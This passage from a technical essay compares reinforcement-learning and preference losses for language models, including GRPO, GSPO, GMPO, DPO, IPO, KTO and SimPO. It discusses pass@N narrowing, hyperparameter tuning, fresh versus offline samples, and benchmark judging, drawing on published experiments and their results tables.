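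They think the batch-wide standard deviation works because it prevents the very large updates that arise when nearly all responses to a prompt get the same reward. Dividing every prompt's advantages by the same number also keeps the updates independent of the reward's scale, without GRPO's difficulty bias.

### One ratio for the whole response

GRPO scores whole responses but computes a separate probability ratio for each token, and a token's gradient is proportional to its ratio. A single token whose probability has risen sharply since sampling can therefore dominate an update. Clipping doesn't always prevent this, because the minimum in GRPO's objective keeps the unclipped ratio when a token from a wrong response has become much more likely.

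Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole response, adjusted for length. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\rho_{i,t}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes GMPO, which is identical to GSPO except in how it clips. GMPO clips each token's ratio before taking the geometric mean, whereas GSPO takes the mean first and then clips it.

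Suppose a wrong response has four tokens with ratios of 1, 1, 1 and 16. GRPO weights their gradients by 1, 1, 1 and 16, while GSPO and GMPO both weight all four by 2. This makes the update steadier but less precise, because the token that has drifted furthest in the wrong direction gets the same weight as the other three.

| Starting model | Test | GRPO | GMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Average of five maths benchmarks | 42.5 | 43.9 |
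| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of five maths benchmarks | 51.2 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Average of five maths benchmarks | 59.3 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct-7B | Geometry3K (geometry with diagrams) | 53.3 | 54.7 |
| 32B mixture-of-experts Qwen model | MATH500 | 94.6 | 96.7 |

GMPO scores higher in every row, but the gains in the maths averages are based on few questions, and Zhao and colleagues generated one answer to each. The largest gain is 4.1 points, and more than half of it comes from a benchmark of 83 questions, on which GMPO answered nine more correctly.

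GMPO also uses a wider clipping range than GRPO, from 0.67 to 1.49 instead of 0.8 to 1.2. Standard GMPO scored 52.7 on the 7B maths model. With a range close to GRPO's it still scored 52.4, so the wider range isn't the main source of the gain. Without clipping, it scored 52.3. Clipping the product of all the ratios, which is close to GSPO's approach, gave 52.6, too close to the standard score to show whether it is better to clip individual tokens or whole responses. Zhao and colleagues prefer to clip tokens because the ratios then stay in a narrower range, and because clipping a whole response discards everything the policy could have learned from it.

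### New solutions or more frequent ones?

A higher score doesn't show whether training has taught a model to solve new problems. DeepSeekMath's training with GRPO, for example, didn't raise pass@N, the chance that at least one of N answers is correct. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}N = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@N at the same time. Here is a made-up example with two problems:

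| | $p$, first problem | $p$, second problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.01 | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 0.9 | 0.001 | 45% | 70% |

The trained policy is much better if it has one attempt but much worse if it has 512. Performance on a single attempt matters more for a chatbot, while performance over many attempts may matter more for a system that can check its answers automatically and keep trying.

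*Rewarding the Unlikely* reports this pattern in theorem proving. The researchers used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT on 9,600 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and tested it on 200 others. GRPO substantially raised the success rate when the model had up to 16 attempts at each theorem. The benefit shrank as the number of attempts grew, and with hundreds of attempts the trained model did worse than the one it started from.

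Yue and colleagues (2025) had found the same crossover. According to *Rewarding the Unlikely*, they argue that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mainly concentrates a model's output on correct answers that the base model could already produce.

Pass@N can overstate the base model's ability when the checker looks only at the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a policy guessing at random has about a 40% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 512 attempts. A policy can't guess a Lean proof this way, so theorem proving is a more reliable test.

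The researchers traced the decline to what they call *rank bias*. Within each group, they ranked the correct proofs by their probability under the starting model and checked which had become more likely by the end of training. GRPO often increased the probability of proofs that were already likely, but almost never that of the rarest ones. Nothing in GRPO's objective favours likely proofs, so they suspect the optimiser causes the bias. The same bias appeared when they used a small network on a toy problem with 128 possible actions.

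They tried two remedies. One is an *unlikeliness reward*, which reduces the reward for correct proofs to which the policy already assigns a high probability. In a group of 32, a correct proof gets a reward of 0.75 if it is the most likely and 0.99 if it is the least likely. The other is to update the policy more than once on each batch. Likely proofs reach the clipping limit during the first pass, so later passes train the policy on the rare ones. A second pass makes each training step about 37% longer.

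In a single pass through the 9,600 training theorems, with 32 attempts at each, the untrained model solved 7,707, standard GRPO solved 7,860, and GRPO with both remedies solved 8,065. In a larger run with both remedies, pass@128 on the held-out theorems rose from 83.1% to 88.8%.

So GRPO can raise single-attempt success without lowering many-attempt success. DeepSeek's own prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, is further evidence. DeepSeek trained it from the same starting model with GRPO and without these remedies, and it reached 87.5% on the same test. DeepSeek hasn't released its training theorems, so some may resemble those in the test set, but the model also gained two points on a separate public benchmark.

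The difference between finding new solutions and finding the same ones more often is partly a matter of degree, because a language model gives every possible proof some probability. A proof with a probability of one in a million would turn up in about one of every 2,000 sets of 512 attempts. If training raised its probability to 1%, it would turn up in almost every set, and users would reasonably call it new.

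There is little sign that a value function would prevent the narrowing. PPO with a value function also maximises expected reward, which pass@1 measures. VAPO's policy also ended training with less varied output than DAPO's.

When the researchers raised the KL penalty's coefficient from 0.02 to 0.1 and changed nothing else, GRPO no longer fell below the starting model at large numbers of attempts, though it didn't rise much above it either. Lambert reports, however, that KL penalties have become less common as developers have moved from human preferences to verifiable rewards, and that much of the code for training reasoning models turns them off entirely.

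## Which method does best when all are trained and tuned alike?

Researchers who propose a new loss usually compare it with DPO, and they have more reason to tune the new loss than the old one. In these comparisons, the training set-up can matter more than the loss itself. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. ORPO, a loss that combines supervised fine-tuning with preference training, won 14.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 in its original form and 24.1% when they moved the fine-tuning into a separate first stage. A similar loss, ASFT, gained 43 percentage points on a summarisation test after they added a β parameter and tuned it.

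### What to hold fixed

A fair test of two losses starts from the same model and uses the same prompts, responses, judgements and compute for both. Each loss should be tuned separately, with the same amount of searching for good settings, because β has a different meaning in each loss and KTO's best learning rate is usually several times DPO's. The test should also compare answers of similar length or correct for length, since AI judges tend to prefer longer answers.

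DPO and IPO train on the same preference pairs, so a researcher can swap one loss for the other and change nothing else. KTO needs one more step, splitting each pair into a good record and a bad one. GRPO is harder to compare because the model generates its own responses during training, and each response needs a score. If GRPO beats offline DPO, the reason could be the newer responses, the scorer or the loss. To isolate the loss, a researcher has to run DPO online too, with the same scorer.

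Afanasyev and Iov may have undertuned DPO when they compared it and SimPO with their own loss, SLIME. They tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using one random seed, and fixed DPO's β at 0.1 because they regard fixed settings as a way to keep the comparison fair. But when Gorbatovski and colleagues trained one of the same models, Llama 3.2 3B, on the same preference data, DPO did best at β = 0.01. The best value may be different for Afanasyev and Iov, who trained small adapters instead of all the weights, but they didn't search for it.

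### The SimPO comparison

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compared many offline losses, including DPO, IPO and KTO. Their own loss uses the average log-probability per token in place of the log-ratio:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right).$$

SimPO has no reference policy. Its constant γ sets how far the preferred response should lead the rejected one. This resembles IPO's target, but SimPO's loss keeps falling after the lead exceeds γ.

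The comparison used two versions of Mistral-7B. The "Base" version was the pretrained model, fine-tuned on UltraChat, a set of example conversations, and then trained on UltraFeedback's preference pairs. The "Instruct" version was already instruction-tuned. It wrote five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a ranking model picked the best and worst to form a pair. The table gives win rates in percent, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are corrected for length.

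| Method | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, ArenaHard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 1.3 | 17.1 | 12.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 16.2 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 5.6 | 24.5 | 17.9 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 7.0 | 24.5 | 20.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |

Among DPO, IPO and KTO, DPO came first in three columns and KTO in the fourth. The fourth column's ArenaHard scores are too close to rank the three methods, because the benchmark has 500 questions and a win rate near 17% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. IPO came last of the three on AlpacaEval 2 in both set-ups. SimPO has a large lead, though Meng and colleagues designed the method.

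In the KTO paper, KTO beat DPO by 12.5 to 7.8 on AlpacaEval 2 after similar training on UltraFeedback. DPO scored higher in Meng and colleagues' experiment, with 15.1 with the length correction and 12.5 without it, against 13.1 and 9.1 for KTO. DPO did much better there than in the KTO paper, while KTO did about the same or worse. Tuning is a likely reason for the difference. Meng and colleagues stress that every offline method, including DPO, needs well-chosen settings, while the KTO paper's experiments mostly used one default learning rate.

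### A separate search for each loss

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight losses separately, trying at least six values of β for each loss on each model, usually with three or four learning rates. For every loss, they started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same fixed pairs. They used about 651 GPU-days in all.

The losses fall into two types. A *pairwise* loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. A *pointwise* loss separately raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's. The table shows the best result for each loss on three tasks. The first two columns are win rates judged by an AI model, and the third is average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

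| Loss | Type | Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries | Llama 3.1 8B, ArenaHard | Qwen2.5-14B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 35.6 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
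| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

DPO and IPO are within half a point of each other on all three tasks. SimPO's large lead over DPO has shrunk to 2.5 points on ArenaHard, and DPO is ahead of it on maths.

The difference between pairwise and pointwise losses remained. All four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones in the last two columns. To check whether this could be a coincidence, the researchers compared all 70 ways to split the eight losses into two groups of four. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the pairwise–pointwise split gave the most extreme result on every measure. The two groups' results also didn't overlap on Mistral-7B, but they did on the 3-billion-parameter model and in maths on Qwen2.5-7B.

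More tuning can't explain the pairwise lead, because DPO and IPO had 18 combinations of β and learning rate on the 8-billion-parameter model, while each pointwise loss had at least 24. Better evidence for the pairwise advantage comes from losses that differ only in how they combine the two responses' scores. ORPO and ASFT both score a response by the odds of generating it, but ORPO, which is pairwise, reached 20.9% on ArenaHard, while ASFT, which is pointwise, reached 13.5%. With a third kind of score, taken from the AlphaPO method, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% on maths with the 14-billion-parameter model and the pointwise version averaged 29.2%.

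### Where KTO fits

Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test KTO, but APO-Zero is almost the same loss. Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. If we split a pair into two records, set KTO's reference point to zero and give both labels a weight of 1, KTO's total loss is

$$\sigma(-\beta a_w)+\sigma(\beta a_l)=1-\sigma(\beta a_w)+\sigma(\beta a_l).$$

Without a reference point, KTO's loss is APO-Zero's loss plus 1, so the two have the same gradient. The APO-Zero results therefore indicate how this version of KTO does on clean pairs when its hyperparameters are properly searched. APO-Zero scored highest on summaries, slightly behind DPO on ArenaHard with overlapping confidence intervals, and two points behind on maths with the larger model.

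The KTO paper reported a 13.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K. With Qwen2.5-14B, APO-Zero and DPO scored 87.2% and 87.3% on the same benchmark. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the KTO paper trained an older model on general preferences, while the Qwen runs used maths solutions. But KTO's large lead doesn't seem to be a general property of its loss.

### Why pairwise losses might do better

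Adding the same amount to both log-ratios leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but usually changes a pointwise one. Suppose β = 0.1 and the log-ratios are −20 for the chosen response and −25 for the rejected one. DPO's gradient only widens the gap between them, while APO-Zero's also pushes their sum upwards, because its curve is steeper at −20 than at −25.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise training uses up some of the model's capacity on these shared shifts. This would matter little on easy tasks, where the model has capacity to spare, or on very hard ones, where neither kind of loss works well. The difference would then appear at intermediate difficulty, which fits the results for the larger models. The maths scores fit too, since DPO and APO-Zero tie on GSM8K, the easiest of the six benchmarks for these models, while DPO leads by 54.7% to 50.5% on the harder MATH500.

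Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested the idea on synthetic data, but their networks had at most eight hidden units, far fewer than a language model has. The same indifference to shared shifts allows the preferred response to lose probability under DPO and IPO. This seems like a weakness in theory, but it went with higher scores here, and they leave open whether correcting such shifts is good or bad.

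### Why IPO's score doubled

The two studies disagree most clearly on IPO. Both fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraChat and then trained it on UltraFeedback. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, IPO scored 11.8% in the SimPO paper, below DPO, but 24.5% in the later study, the best of eight losses.

The most likely explanation is the choice of β. IPO did best on Mistral-7B at β = 0.001, which sets the target margin at 500, a hundred times the target at β = 0.1. A search that stopped well above 0.001, as Rho's did, would have missed the better setting. This also fits Hugging Face's comparison, where averaging over tokens made IPO's effective β similarly small.

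IPO's tie with DPO reflects well on IPO but doesn't support the theory behind it, because IPO's target margin was so large that few pairs may have reached it. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best settings were β = 0.001 for IPO and 0.003 for DPO. At those values, when a pair's margin has grown from 0 to 100, IPO's push on it has fallen to 80% of its initial strength and DPO's to 85%. The two losses treat a pair almost identically until its margin reaches several hundred, so it isn't surprising that they perform equally well.

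### Fresh samples or a different loss?

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept DPO's loss but varied how often they updated the model that generates the training responses. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In offline DPO, this starting model wrote all the responses before training began. In the *semi-online* runs, they updated the generating model after every 5, 10 or 100 training steps. In online DPO and GRPO, they updated it after every step.

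For maths, a program checked each final answer. DPO paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one. It skipped prompts whose responses were all correct or all incorrect, as GRPO in effect does. For general instructions, a reward model scored the responses, and DPO paired the best with the worst. In each case, DPO and GRPO therefore had the same prompts and the same scorer.

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
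|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, updated every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The first two columns show results for models trained on maths, and the last two for models trained on general instructions. GPT-4-1106 judged the responses for AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4o judged those for ArenaHard.

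We can now separate the two effects. Moving from offline to online DPO changes the age of the responses, and moving from online DPO to GRPO changes the loss:

| Change | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO to online DPO | +5.0 | +3.2 | +29.9 | +12.2 |
| Online DPO to GRPO | −0.6 | −0.8 | −7.9 | +3.9 |

On all four benchmarks, using fresh samples mattered more than the choice of loss. The two online methods were effectively tied on maths. Calandriello and colleagues had earlier found that fresh samples also help IPO.

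In the maths experiments, the DPO runs differed in how they handled the reference policy as well as in how fresh their samples were. The semi-online and online runs updated the reference policy, while offline DPO kept it fixed. Without those updates, online DPO's responses could collapse to very short ones and its reward fell. On general instructions, every run kept the reference policy fixed, so the comparison better isolates the effect of fresh samples, and the gain from them is larger.

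The samples needn't always come from the latest version of the model. On maths, updating the generator every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step, and it lets a developer generate responses in large parallel batches. On general instructions, Lanchantin and colleagues found training too unstable with updates every 100 steps. They used only 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, so the model went through the whole set about three times between updates, with responses from an increasingly outdated generator.

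This comparison uses a simplified GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by response length, which makes it close to Dr. GRPO with a KL term. Dividing by length was less stable when tried. Each set of samples was used for only one update, so clipping had no effect. The result shows that this simplified GRPO and online DPO perform similarly, but it is not evidence about GRPO's normalisation.

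Two further experiments suggest that the choice of loss matters little when the samples are freshly generated. Training DPO on every combination of correct and incorrect responses to a prompt, instead of a single pair, hardly changed its performance. Adding GRPO's loss to that version made no substantial difference either. Increasing GRPO's group size from four responses to eight raised its MATH500 score from 55.7% to 58.1%, but twelve did no better.

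On maths, the policy's choice of next token also became much less varied with both GRPO's and DPO's losses, in every run except offline DPO. The measurement can't rule out the same change in offline DPO, since it used responses that the current policy hadn't written. DAPO tries to prevent this problem by changing GRPO's clipping.

### Can a changed loss replace fresh samples?

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) used DPO, KTO and GRPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions. Online training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training, but the gap disappeared when they trained on the same offline data with modified "humanline" versions of the losses.

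The modification replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy every few steps. It also clips each token's log-ratio, with different upper and lower limits, before computing the loss. Suppose a three-token response has log-ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and −6, and the lower limit is −1. Clipping changes the total from −5.7 to −0.7, and the third token no longer contributes to the gradient. GRPO already clips probability ratios, but standard DPO and KTO have no comparable clipping.

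The argument for humanline losses uses the part of prospect theory that KTO leaves out, the way people distort probabilities. In the paper's example, a gambler has a 60% chance of winning $50 and a 20% chance of winning $100, but weighs them as if they were 50% and 30%. Liu and colleagues argue that training should use outputs in proportion to how likely people perceive them to be. Samples from the current policy approximate those proportions better than old data from another model. Liu and colleagues also prove that clipping in PPO and GRPO is a special case of a sampling rule based on the same distortion.

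The proof assumes that people distort the probabilities of text as they do those of money. The gambling experiments can't establish that, and the recipe may work for simpler reasons. Updating the reference policy lets the policy keep moving away from where it started, and clipping reduces the influence of tokens whose probabilities differ most between the policy that generated the data and the current one.

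Liu and colleagues found that humanline training closes the gap between offline and online training on some datasets, but not all. It does so when the starting model already gives the offline responses a high average probability per token. On maths, humanline GRPO could sample new responses up to 64 times less often without doing worse. They report that training was up to six times faster than with the online versions.

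This seems to conflict with Lanchantin and colleagues' results, in which offline DPO fell far behind even though its responses came from the starting model and so should have been probable enough. But they used standard DPO, which keeps the reference policy fixed and doesn't clip tokens. If the humanline explanation is right, updating the reference policy and clipping tokens while training on the same offline pairs should recover most of the 30 points lost on AlpacaEval 2. That experiment would show whether offline training falls behind because its responses are old or because standard losses handle old responses badly.

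None of these four comparisons includes tuned versions of all three methods, IPO, KTO and GRPO. Combining their results is the closest substitute, but the comparisons use different models, data and judges.

### What the scores measure

AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which is normally the judge too. Its length correction can change which method comes first. In Meng and colleagues' Instruct experiment, a loss called CPO had a higher raw win rate than DPO (28.8% to 24.9%) but a lower one after the correction (23.8% to 26.8%). MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates answers to 80 questions out of 10, barely separates the methods, which all scored between 7.5 and 7.8 on the same Instruct model.

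A length correction in the benchmark doesn't remove length bias from training. Lanchantin and colleagues' reward model also favoured long answers, and their online models learnt to write them. The researchers therefore chose the checkpoint with the highest length-adjusted reward, and this choice affects all their scores on general instructions.

GRPO and online DPO perform similarly enough that the choice of judge can also change which one wins. On ArenaHard, Lanchantin and colleagues found that GRPO beat online DPO when GPT-4o was the judge, but lost to it when GPT-4-1106 was.

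Maths benchmarks avoid AI judges but test a different skill, so a ranking of losses on chat may not hold for maths. Online DPO on general instructions raised the 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 32.0% to 62.8% with GPT-4o as the judge, above the 43.5% of the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The same training lowered its MATH500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, while the larger model scored 67.2%. Training on general and maths prompts together gave 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 57.3% on MATH500, so improving one skill doesn't have to weaken the other.

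A more basic gap is that neither study measures how much its results would change if the training were repeated. Gorbatovski and colleagues average their maths scores over four seeds, and Lanchantin and colleagues compute standard errors from 50 seeds, but those seeds capture only the variation in a given model's answers, which is why even the untrained models have a spread. Gorbatovski and colleagues partly address this by averaging each loss's three best settings, and on AlpacaEval 2 with the 8-billion-parameter model, every pairwise loss still beat every pointwise one. The half-point differences between DPO and IPO have no such support, and a second training run could easily reverse them.
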